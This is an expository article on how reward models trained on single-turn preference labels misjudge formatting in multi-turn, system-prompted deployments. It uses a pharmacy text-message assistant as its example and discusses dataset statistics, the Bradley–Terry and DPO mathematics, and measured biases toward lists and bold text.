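# Single-turn preference labels and multi-turn, system-prompted deployment: the gap and its effects on formatting

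## Preference labels, reward models and the context of a reply

A preference label records that a human or AI judge preferred one reply to another in a given context. Companies that build chat assistants first train their language models on web text and later tune them on large numbers of these labels. The labels shape much of what a user first notices about an assistant, such as its tone, the length of its answers, and whether it writes in paragraphs or uses headings and bullet points.

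Much of the open preference-label data consists of single questions without any context. In a product, the same question often reaches the model along with standing instructions from the operator (the business that built the product), earlier messages, or database records. A reply that suits the question alone may not suit the product, for example because of its formatting. Many models format their answers with Markdown, which uses plain-text marks for headings, bold, lists and tables. If the product's software doesn't convert these marks into layout, the customer sees raw asterisks and pound signs.

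### How a pair of replies becomes a label

After only its first stage of training, a language model just continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces the right name and then drifts into executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further tuning, gives the name and the dates in office, then stops.

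Worked examples of good answers teach a model to respond in question-and-answer form, while according to Lambert, preference labels largely teach style. He illustrates format with two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence, and the other has headings, a numbered list of things to do tonight and bullets for things to do every day. He calls the second richer, and it probably is for somebody reading in a chat window.

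*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors were shown prompts, each with between four and nine replies to rank. A ranking of K replies yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. Other developers show labellers two replies side by side and ask how much better one is on a five- or eight-point scale, though training usually uses only which reply was preferred.

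These labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The labels also come without reasons, so a labeller who picked the bulleted reply because it was more accurate leaves the same record as one who liked the bullets. The labellers had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller's reading of a prompt could differ from what its author wanted.

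### Fitting a reward model

Nobody can label every reply that a model might produce, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. The usual starting point is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers a to b at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, and let the score depend on the context x, the formula becomes

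P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two replies have equal scores, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the preference labels as probable as possible. For each pair with winner a and loser b, it minimises the loss −log σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)). This loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the winner two points above the loser, and about 2.13 when it scores the winner two points below, which leads to a larger correction.

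The reward model is normally a language model with a different last layer, one that outputs a single number in place of a prediction of the next word. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which accompanies an open set of human labels, describes a reward model that computes this number from the network's internal state at the end of the reply. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar design that starts from a 72-billion-parameter chat model and makes one pass through the human labels, since longer training brought no gain. The state at the end of the reply depends on all the text before it. A system prompt at the top can therefore change the score, provided that training has given the network some reason to use it. (A newer kind, the generative reward model, writes a critique of the reply first and derives a score from the critique.)

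The formula is an approximation. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that it cannot represent cycles, where judges prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Another property matters more for the gap between labels and products. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the context, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy (the language model in training). For example, adding five points to the score of every reply to one question changes neither. A label therefore compares replies only within one context. Labels on bare questions determine score differences between replies to those questions, but how the reward model scores the same replies below a system prompt depends on how the network generalises.

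### Training the policy

Developers then train the policy to write replies that score well. They do not let it chase the score freely, because the reward model is only reliable on text that resembles the text it learned from. The standard objective is to maximise

average r(x,y) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where y is a reply drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that starting point, and β sets the price of moving. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues applied a version of it at every token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

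The objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each reply the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A habit that the reward model favours becomes more common, and the smaller β is, the more common it becomes.

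Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that solution to express the reward of a reply as β times the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), plus a term in Z(x) that cancels when comparing replies to the same context. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

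Training with a separate reward model uses two sets of contexts. The reward model learns from labelled contexts, and the policy is then trained on contexts that need no labels. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the policy. A developer could include system prompts in one set but not the other. Each episode of InstructGPT's policy training consisted of one prompt, one reply and one reward, so the reward did not depend on what a user might have written next.

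### The four parts of a context

In a chat product, x = (s, h, o, u). The system prompt s contains the operator's standing instructions, which the end user usually does not see. The history h contains the earlier turns, each consisting of one user message and the reply to it. The latest user message is u, and the tool outputs o are the text that programs have returned to the model since u, such as a search result or a database record.

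*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes a notation for such inputs and divides them in nearly the same way. The notation has a system role for instructions and tool descriptions, a user role, an assistant role for the model's earlier output, and a tool role for results. Real software doesn't always separate the roles this clearly, and the notation also lets a developer put tool results under the user role.

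A language model takes in a single sequence, so developers distribute it with a chat template, a short piece of code that joins the system prompt and the other messages. The template that Lambert prints and explains goes through the list of messages, writing a marker with the role's name before each one and an end marker after it. It finishes with the marker that opens the assistant's next message, and the model continues from there. At the sixth turn, the template includes all five earlier turns in the sequence again, with the system prompt still at the top.

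*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that the markers differ between model families. The names of the roles differ too. OpenAI's format guide for its gpt-oss models puts the operator's instructions in a "developer" message and reserves "system" for details like the current date. In the guide's complete example with a tool, the instructions come first, followed by the user's question, the model's call to the tool, the tool's output and the opening of the reply. The last thing before a reply is often a block of data, with the user's question further up.

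A single-turn label without a system prompt fills only u and leaves the other three parts empty or nearly empty. Some templates insert a stock sentence when the developer supplies no system prompt. According to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), LLaDA-8B's template adds nothing, while Dream-7B's adds "You are a helpful assistant." The stock sentence is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any particular product.

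The Bradley–Terry formula works for contexts of any length, and some developers collected labels on multi-turn conversations early on. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an Anthropic project in which crowdworkers held whole conversations with the model and chose between two replies at each of its turns. The contexts for those labels therefore include h as well as u.

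### One question in two settings

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy runs an assistant that answers customers by text message, and its system prompt specifies plain text under 320 characters. A customer asks in her sixth turn how to refill her prescription, and the assistant has just looked her up in the pharmacy's database. An annotator working for the model's developer sees the same question without any of this context.

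| | Pharmacy's text-message assistant | Annotator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (s) | Help the pharmacy's customers; plain text, under 320 characters | Empty |
| History (h) | Five turns: she has given her name and date of birth, asked about opening hours and settled on the Mill Road branch | Empty |
| Latest user message (u) | "How do I refill my prescription?" | "How do I refill my prescription?" |
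| Tool outputs (o) | Her record: amlodipine (a blood-pressure medicine), one refill left, ready by 4 pm if she orders now | Empty |
| Where the reply appears | A phone's message screen, without Markdown | A browser window that renders Markdown |

For the annotator, a good reply is a short guide, perhaps with a bold heading, numbered steps (check the label for remaining refills, contact the pharmacy by phone or app, allow a day or two) and a note on what to do when no refills remain. The annotator doesn't know which pharmacy or medicine the question concerns, so a reply that covers the common cases is more useful than one that guesses. The list also lets a reader skip to the step that applies.

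A good reply to the customer might be the 132-character message "You have 1 refill left on your amlodipine. Reply YES and we will have it ready at Mill Road after 4 pm today. Please bring photo ID." The guide would exceed the operator's length limit, display its formatting marks, and tell her to look up the number of refills, which the database had just returned.

Part of this difference is about content. The reply to the customer would look fabricated to the annotator, who sees no mention of amlodipine or Mill Road. To see the effect of format alone, we can compare the same two replies in both settings. One is the formatted guide, and the other is two plain, general sentences that tell the reader to call the pharmacy at the number on the label, or to see a doctor if no refills remain. An annotator who sees only the question could reasonably prefer the guide. For the pharmacy's next text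 message, the plain sentences should be preferred, because they at least follow the operator's instructions and suit a phone.

The two judgements are consistent because the score r(x,y) takes the context x as an input. One reward function can therefore rank the guide first when x contains only u and last when x contains all four parts. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour also make style depend on context. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024) describes an "interactive" setting, on by default, under which the assistant uses Markdown and a chatty style, and the later edition (OpenAI, 2025) lets users or developers override some of the defaults. But a dataset of only bare questions contains no pair in which the plain sentences are preferred for the pharmacy's reasons.

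The screen, in the last row of the table, is a separate difficulty because it is not part of x. The pharmacy's model has no access to the phone and can only infer the display from the operator's request for plain text. The annotator's window also influences the label but is not recorded in the data. In *Lecture 8* of his course on these methods, Lambert remarks that every labelling interface shapes the preference it captures, and a window that renders Markdown must make replies that use it look at least a little better.

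Ouyang and colleagues also encountered the problem of missing context. Their prompts came from a public test page and included no production traffic from customers. They first asked labellers to mark potentially harmful outputs, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. They instead asked for narrower judgements, including whether a reply would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. This gave labellers an imaginary deployment to judge against, but a generic one with no character limit or database.

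A model tuned on bare questions may still answer the pharmacy's customer in plain text rather than with a bulleted guide. The reward model and the policy both start as language models that have some grasp of what "plain text" means, and tuning can carry over to cases that the labels barely cover. InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. A model might similarly follow an operator's formatting instruction, or it might use lists anyway because thousands of labels have reinforced a preference for them. The Bradley–Terry loss on bare questions is the same in either case.

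## What preference datasets and production traffic contain

How often a model meets a case like the pharmacy's without having learned from anything similar depends on what share of preference labels are for bare questions, with no system prompt or earlier turns, and what share of production requests include either. Nobody has published complete figures for either share. The partial figures show that some of the largest private label collections average more turns than ordinary logged chats, so the gap is not simply between single-turn labels and multi-turn products.

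### Open preference data

Anthropic released the labels from its crowdworkers' conversations as HH-RLHF, one of the first large open preference datasets. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, lists about 166,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, with an average of 3.0 turns. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists 338,704 conversations for the same dataset, with an average of 2.3 turns. The conversation count is about twice the comparison count, probably because each comparison was counted as two transcripts, one per reply. The turn averages presumably also differ because of counting methods, so a gap of half a turn between two datasets may mean nothing if different people counted the turns.

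On Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor either votes or keeps chatting until one model seems better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report 243,329 conversations up to January 2024, with an average of 1.3 turns. Every conversation has at least one turn, so at most 30% of them went past the first. An earlier release of 33,000 conversations averaged 1.2 turns.

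The same site also offers ordinary chats with a single model. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations from all of the site's interfaces, averages 2.0 turns. Conversations with votes are thus shorter on average than the site's conversations overall, perhaps because visitors who already prefer one of the first two replies vote and leave.

Other open sets take their prompts from existing collections. UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, belongs to a generation of datasets that drew on sources such as ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered), academic task collections and HH-RLHF, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The human-labelled HelpSteer3 set uses prompts from ShareGPT and from WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations. Its contexts average 3.5 turns, and its annotators judged only the last reply. If "turn" means a single message, as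 in some papers, 3.5 turns are only about 2.25 exchanges.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models, including the Tulu and Olmo families, along with their training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the top tenth of the Tulu 3 preference mixture contains 27,222 pairs, which implies a total of roughly 272,000. It also reports 259,786 pairs in the mixture for Olmo 3's Instruct model.

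*Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the developers added synthetic multi-turn conversations because people commonly use chat models over several turns. They built two sets of 5,000 prompts each, which together make up just under 4% of the preference mixture if each prompt yielded one pair. The multi-turn share could be higher, because some of the other prompts may also have earlier turns. The paper's prompt inventory lists 227,579 tool-use prompts for the stage that trains on worked examples and none for the preference stage.

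In the table below, "not reported" means that the papers supplying the rest of the row give no figure.

| Preference data | Judge | Size | Turns per conversation | With a system prompt | With tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | About 166,000 comparisons | 2.3 or 3.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chatbot Arena votes to January 2024 | Site visitors | 243,329 conversations | 1.3 | Not reported | None |
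| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Hired annotators | 40,476 samples | 3.5 in the context | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tulu 3 mixture | AI model | About 272,000 pairs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Olmo 3 Instruct mixture | Heuristic and GPT judge | 259,786 pairs | Not reported; about 4% from multi-turn sets | Not reported | None listed |
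| Meta's private data, Llama 2 | Hired annotators | 1,418,091 comparisons | 3.9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta's private data, Llama 3 | Hired annotators | Not reported | 3.8 | Not reported | Part of a category with 5.89% of comparisons |

Researchers who compare preference datasets routinely publish tables with columns for turns, tokens, languages and annotators, but not for system prompts. Some of the datasets may well contain system prompts, but they are unlikely to contain many operator instructions, because most of their prompts come from people typing into general chat windows or from collections of tasks.

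### Private labels with long histories

Meta's two rows are the best evidence that preference labels need not be single-turn. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators held multi-turn dialogues with the models and compared replies at every turn.

Token counts in the Llama 2 report show roughly how much earlier dialogue preference examples contain. In the single-turn sets, the average prompt and reply add up to the whole example. OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, for instance, average 336.0 tokens of prompt and 35.1 of reply, for a total of 371.1. In Meta's own data, the latest message and reply account for 265.5 of 798.5 tokens, so about two thirds of the average example must be earlier dialogue. The same calculation for Llama 3 gives 68%.

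The open sets that Meta lists beside its own data differ greatly from it, with 89% of their roughly 1.5 million comparisons belonging to sets with exactly one turn. Over a million of these comparisons come from one collection of Stack Exchange forum answers, and without it the single-turn share falls to about 64%. Most open label data in 2023 was single-turn with or without that collection, but the size of that majority depends a lot on whether one counts forum answers as data for training a chat assistant.

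Multi-turn preference data may still lack system prompts. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's early tuned models tended to forget a standing instruction after a few turns, even though their preference data averaged nearly four turns per dialogue. Meta responded by creating synthetic fine-tuning dialogues, attaching an instruction to every user message while the model generated replies, then keeping it only in the first turn of the training example.

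Small numbers of labels on replies that use tools have also existed for some time. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web and show evidence for its answers. DeepMind trained Sparrow's reward model on 17,211 per-turn comparisons, including 11,117 from sets where the replies could include search evidence. But the history given to the reward model left out all earlier search queries and results. Unlike the pharmacy's database record, which is part of the context, the evidence was part of the reply being judged.

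In the Llama 3 data, "reasoning and tools" comparisons averaged 1.6 turns, against 4.1 for general English, so the comparisons that might involve tools had the fewest turns on average. A later open collection, *Search Arena* (2025), has 24,000 conversations with search-equipped models. The paper contrasts them with the ordinary Arena data, where the models had no tools.

### Fine-tuning data is a separate matter

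*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 95% of the 0.94 million examples in Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning mixture are single-turn. This frequently cited figure describes the worked examples used before preference training, not preference labels. For comparison, the paper reports that SmolTalk, an open fine-tuning mixture of about 1.1 million examples, is roughly 70% multi-turn.

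The difference follows from the developers' goals. Tulu's developers wanted broad reasoning skill and filled over a third of their mixture with mathematics, while SmolTalk's developers wanted small models that converse well. A developer could still pair single-turn worked examples with multi-turn preference labels, or do the reverse. But the Tulu figure means that a model trained on that mixture sees few long conversations before preference training, so it would have less multi-turn training to draw on if the preference data contained only bare questions.

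### Logged chats

Public logs record how people use general chat interfaces. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models from April to August 2023, and nearly half of its conversations are with one model, Vicuna-13B. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) removed its single-exchange conversations, which left 334,319, about a third of the dataset. *WildChat* (2024) reports an average of 2.52 turns per conversation in its ChatGPT logs. About 41% have multiple turns, and 3.7% have more than ten.

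| Logged conversations | Average turns | Median turns | Share with more than one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.0 | 1 | 33% |
| WildChat | 2.52 | 1 | 41% |
| ShareChat | 4.62 | 2 | Not reported |

The last row comes from *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 conversations from five chat platforms. People chose to share these conversations and may be more likely to share a long, successful exchange than a quick lookup, so the averages are probably higher than in ordinary use.

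The other two collections have their own distortions. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical messages in theirs and suspected that scripts had submitted them in batches. Repetition is also common in the newer and larger WildChat-4.8M. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a filter for frequently repeated wording that cut 1,016,665 English conversations, already free of exact duplicates, to 247,830. If the repeated queries are mostly single questions, they lower the average number of turns. The logs would then be a poor guide to how long a person's conversation typically lasts, although they would still describe what the service received.

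Subject to these cautions, the median logged conversation in both large collections is a single question, so a dataset of single questions matches a good part of public chat reasonably well. Meta's labeled dialogues average 3.8 and 3.9 turns, more than the average chat in either log.

### Traffic through programming interfaces

Chat logs leave out most of what operators build, because operators' products reach models through an API. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of API traffic. It analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from developers and end users to hundreds of models. Most of its trend data ends in November 2025. Its authors work at OpenRouter and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

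They found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000, while the average reply grew from about 150 to 400. The average Llama 3 preference example had around 760 tokens of context before the reply. That is half the OpenRouter average of early 2024, around when Meta was preparing Llama 3, and about an eighth of the later average. (Labels in newer private collections may be much longer, but Meta's is the one with published figures.)

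Programming accounts for most of the growth in prompt length. Requests about code routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories have stayed short and changed little. Programming's share of all tokens rose from roughly 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year, but the study's category tags are consistent only from May 2025, so the starting figure is less reliable. Prompts to a customer-service assistant like the pharmacy's may not have grown at all.

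The study's length figures are also not fully consistent. The average combined length of prompt and reply is given as just over 5,400 tokens in late 2025, which is less than the average given for the prompt alone. Different time windows or averaging methods might explain this. The direction of the trend seems reliable, but the exact values are approximate.

Aubakirova and colleagues measured tool use as the share of tokens in requests that ended with the model calling a tool. The share rose through 2025, with a spike in May that they traced largely to one sizable account. A single customer could therefore visibly change the figure for the whole platform, and smaller effects of this kind would be hard to spot.

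The measure also misses a case that is important for formatting. If a model calls a database twice and then answers the customer, the measure counts the first two requests because they end in tool calls. It does not count the third, in which the model writes its answer with both results in the context, because that request ends normally.

The records also depend on who uses the service. Over half of its usage comes from outside the United States, and more than half of the tokens sent to open-weight models (models that anyone can download) are for roleplay. Large companies can buy access directly from a model's developer, and people who run small models on their own machines never appear in the records. The authors call the platform a representative view of usage in one place, but elsewhere they describe their findings on model size as observations about the platform rather than the whole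 ecosystem. It is safer to treat the prompt lengths as observations about the platform too.

Aubakirova and colleagues based the study on metadata such as token counts, model names and the reason a request ended, and had no access to the text of prompts or replies. To sort requests by topic, OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of them and shared only the resulting categories. This sample includes only users who agreed to it in return for lower prices. The classifier reads up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, all of which could be the operator's if the request opens with a long system prompt.

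OpenAI and Anthropic also publish usage analyses, which the OpenRouter team cites as precedents. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* covers the company's own chat application. OpenAI supplies the standing instructions there, so even a perfect description of that traffic would provide little information about the instructions that outside operators write.

### Conversations, requests and tokens

These sources appear to disagree partly because they use different units. Chat logs are usually measured in conversations, while the OpenRouter trends are mostly measured in tokens. A model receives requests, and the request at each turn includes all the earlier turns.

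About 60% of the replies in *WildChat* follow earlier turns, even though 59% of its conversations have only one turn. The average conversation has 2.52 turns, so 1.52 of every 2.52 requests are follow-ups. The same calculation gives 50% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, where only a third of conversations go past one exchange.

Tokens shift the balance much further. Zheng and colleagues give averages of 69.5 tokens for a user's message and 214.5 for a reply. If every message and reply had that length, request number k in a conversation would contain k messages and k − 1 replies. The input over T turns would come to

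69.5 · T(T + 1)/2 + 214.5 · T(T − 1)/2 tokens,

which is 69.5 for a single question and 13,475 for a conversation of ten turns. The next table applies this to an imaginary service with 90 single questions and 10 ten-turn conversations.

| Unit | 90 single questions | 10 ten-turn conversations | Share from the long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Requests | 90 | 100 | 53% |
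| Input tokens | 6,255 | 134,750 | 96% |

All three shares describe the same activity by the same people. A reader who knew only the last one might conclude that hardly anybody still asks an isolated question. Aubakirova and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they state that the median request is no longer a simple question, but their evidence consists of averages and shares of tokens, which don't establish the median. For example, if ninety requests have 500 tokens each and ten have 56,000 each, the average is 6,050 tokens but the median is 500.

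The study's figures imply that programming accounts for roughly 15% of requests, if it makes up half of all tokens and its requests run to 20,000 tokens against an overall average of 6,000. The study also reports that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones, which would give 20% to 25%. On either estimate, most requests on the platform were probably not about programming.

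For formatting, requests are the most useful of the three units, because a model formats each reply separately and annotators also judge one reply at a time. Counted this way, Meta's labels again look fairly close to chat. If annotators compared replies at every turn of dialogues that averaged 3.8 turns, about 74% of the labels had some history, compared with 60% of the replies in WildChat. Requests work less well as a unit for agents, because a program that calls tools thirty times may produce only one reply that a person reads.

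### What outsiders can and cannot count

The number of turns is the best documented of the three differences between labels and products. Turns are easy to count without understanding the text, and both label sets and chat logs usually come with an average turn count. The gap varies by developer. Arena votes have fewer turns than the chats on the same site, Olmo 3's preference mixture includes a small synthetic multi-turn supplement, and Meta's private labels have more turns than either of the large public chat logs.

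There is less evidence on tools, but it more consistently suggests a gap. Tool use grew on OpenRouter throughout 2025. On the labelling side, the Arena votes include no tool use, the Olmo 3 inventory lists all of its tool-use prompts under the earlier training stage, and tools share a category that makes up less than 6% of Meta's Llama 3 data. The other developers may have privately labelled far more tool use since then.

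System prompts are hidden from the public because operators often regard them as part of a product's design, and a provider that stores them cannot simply publish its customers' text. A provider could still publish how many requests contain a system prompt and how long those prompts are, because messages carry role labels and counting tokens by role reveals none of the wording. OpenRouter's study reports a single total for the whole prompt. Such a record would show the length and time of the pharmacy's request, and perhaps a tool call, but the instruction to write plain text under 320 characters would be counted only as part of the total.

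## How a reward learned from bare prompts misjudges formatting

The open preference sets appear to contain few operator instructions, so their labels don't train a reward model to limit its preference for headings and lists to replies that will be read in a chat window. When a developer uses such a model to score replies to the pharmacy's customers, lists get roughly the same bonus as they did on bare questions, unless the model has already learned to some extent that "plain text" should cancel it.

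A good deal depends on that "unless", and some simple numbers show how much.

### A reward model with one formatting weight

Suppose that in ordinary contexts a formatted reply beats an equally good plain one 69% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of +0.8. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and in the Bradley–Terry formula they equal the difference between the two replies' scores. When the operator has asked for plain text, the formatted reply wins only 4.7% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of −3.0. Suppose also that one pair in a hundred comes from a plain-text context.

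Now take a very simple reward model that adds a single weight w to the score of any formatted reply, whatever the context. To make the labels as probable as possible, w has to match the overall share of formatted wins:

σ(w) = 0.99 × 0.690 + 0.01 × 0.047 ≈ 0.684, so w ≈ +0.77.

The plain-text pairs only lower the weight from 0.80 to 0.77. In plain-text contexts, the learned bonus has the wrong sign and is off by almost four points. A developer might not notice, because this reward model would pick the winner in 68.4% of new pairs from the same mixture, compared with 69.3% for a model that handled both contexts perfectly.

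The error in the reward changes how often the model formats, because the best policy is π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Suppose the model formats 10% of its replies in the plain-text context before this stage. If formatted and plain replies are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of formatting by exp(0.77/β). At β = 0.5 that is a factor of about 4.7, which raises the share of formatted replies to about 34%. At β = 0.1 it is about 2,200, which raises the share to over 99%.

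| Bonus for formatting in the plain-text context | Formatted replies at β = 0.5 | Formatted replies at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.77 (learned from the mixture) | 34% | 99.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| −3.0 (correct) | 0.03% | Practically none |

These values are for the exact optimum, and real training stops well before it. The β values are ordinary, though: *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1 for DPO in its formatting experiments, and *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used 0.03.

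The example also assumes that the developer trains the policy on contexts with plain-text instructions. If the policy trains only on bare questions, the reward model never scores a reply that follows such an instruction. The habit then appears in the pharmacy's deployment only to the extent that the policy generalises it from bare questions.

### A separate weight for plain-text contexts

The obvious fix is to add a second weight, v, that applies only when a reply is formatted and the system prompt asks for plain text. The formatting bonus is then w in ordinary contexts and w + v in plain-text contexts. The right value of v here is −3.8.

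If the labels include no plain-text contexts, though, v never enters the loss, so a value of −3.8 fits the data as well as 0 or +10. If v starts at zero, gradient descent leaves it there, and formatting keeps its full bonus of +0.8 in the pharmacy's text messages.

A real reward model differs from this in ways that could help or hurt. It starts from a chat model that has partly learned what "plain text" means, so its equivalent of v may already be negative. It also uses the same parameters for every context, with no weight reserved for this purpose, so training on bare questions shifts v too, and nobody can work out its final value on paper.

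A few labels settle the matter quickly. Take n clean pairs, each with the same content in a formatted and a plain version, judged below a plain-text instruction. The standard error of the estimated log-odds is

1 / √(n · p · (1 − p)), where p is the formatted reply's chance of winning.

With p = 0.047 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.47, so the estimate will usually fall between about −3.5 and −2.5. Ten pairs would be enough to get the sign right, because they would mislead only if the formatted reply won at least five of them, which has a probability of about 1 in 20,000.

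Covering one known instruction therefore takes few preference pairs. If 1% of a set the size of Olmo 3's preference mixture came from plain-text contexts, it would contain about 2,600 such pairs, far more than the calculation requires. The one-weight model would still fail on that data because it cannot represent an exception, but a neural network can.

Operators write many formatting instructions besides "plain text". One wants a single paragraph unless the customer asks for steps, another wants at most three bullets, and a third wants text that a speech program can read aloud. Labeling 100 pairs for each of a thousand such instructions would take 100,000 comparisons, about 60% of the number in HH-RLHF, without covering combinations or rephrasings. Some operators only imply a format, for example by mentioning that replies go out as text messages. Developers cannot label every case, so they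 have to rely on the network to generalize from the instructions they did label.

### How strong the taste for structure is

The +0.8 is an assumption, but the figure in published label sets is similar. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two replies had list formatting, it was the preferred reply 65.5% of the time, or log-odds of +0.64.

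*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) analysed votes from LMArena and found that Markdown headings, lists and bold add 19 points to a reply's win rate after controlling for length. In Community Alignment, another open set of human labels, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a reply's win rate by 48 points. If those effects are symmetric around 50%, they correspond to log-odds of about +0.4 and +1.05 in favour of formatting. No comparable measurement supports the −3.0, which rests only on the assumption that annotators who can see a plain-text instruction would nearly always choose the plain reply.

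These figures are all correlations, and a formatted reply may win because it is also more thorough. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added reply length and counts of headers, lists and bold text to the site's Bradley–Terry regression. Length was the dominant style factor, and the Markdown effects were secondary. They acknowledged that they could not rule out a link between length and quality.

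Experiments on reward models can isolate the effect of formatting better, because a researcher can edit a reply and score it again. Zhang and colleagues took replies that used bold text or lists, removed that formatting, and compared the scores of the two versions over 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased reward model should score each version higher about half the time.

| Scorer | Prefers the version with bold | Prefers the version with a list |
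|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3 8B) | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | 98% | 50.5% |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX, retrained to remove other biases) | 77.5% | 84% |
| Zephyr 7B's DPO reward | 37.5% | 50% |

The preference for formatting is common but varies widely, and it depends on the training labels. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these separate ratings explain why formatting mattered less in that dataset. Removing biases one at a time can leave others worse: OffsetBias reduced other biases, but the preference for lists grew.

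Bharadwaj and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and a more careful method, in which a language model rewrites the reply twice so that traces of the rewriting appear in both versions. The newer models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of cases. This figure and the 65.5% in the training labels measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show that the models exaggerate the preference. The test counts which version scores higher and ignores the margin, so a reward model that had learned a bonus of exactly +0.64 would favor the structured version in every pair with equal content.

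Comparing the models' choices with people's on the same pairs is a better check. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority. The reward models disagreed with that majority in about 15% of the pairs for structure, the lowest rate of the five features, and in more than half of them for jargon and for vagueness. The prompts for structure were single English sentences from Chatbot Arena that ended in a question mark. On bare questions, open reward models seem to have learned a preference that people share. Tests like this can't show whether the same models also apply it in contexts where people would not want lists.

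### How little data shifts it

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many labels it takes to create such a bias. They removed all examples with lists from a filtered version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. Under this model, the list version of a response had a win rate of 51%, close to chance. They then mixed in pairs that differed only in the list, and always labelled the list version as preferred. Adding 0.14% raised the list version's win rate to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs they started from, 0.14% is about 100 pairs.

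That is the same number as in the calculation for plain-text contexts, and it supports the idea that a network can learn a formatting rule from very few clean labels. But the effect was weaker than the calculation suggests. Because every added label favoured lists, a dedicated weight would have kept growing until the list version won almost every comparison. So 100 pairs may teach a real reward model only a partial exception for "plain text", which probably wouldn't satisfy an operator.

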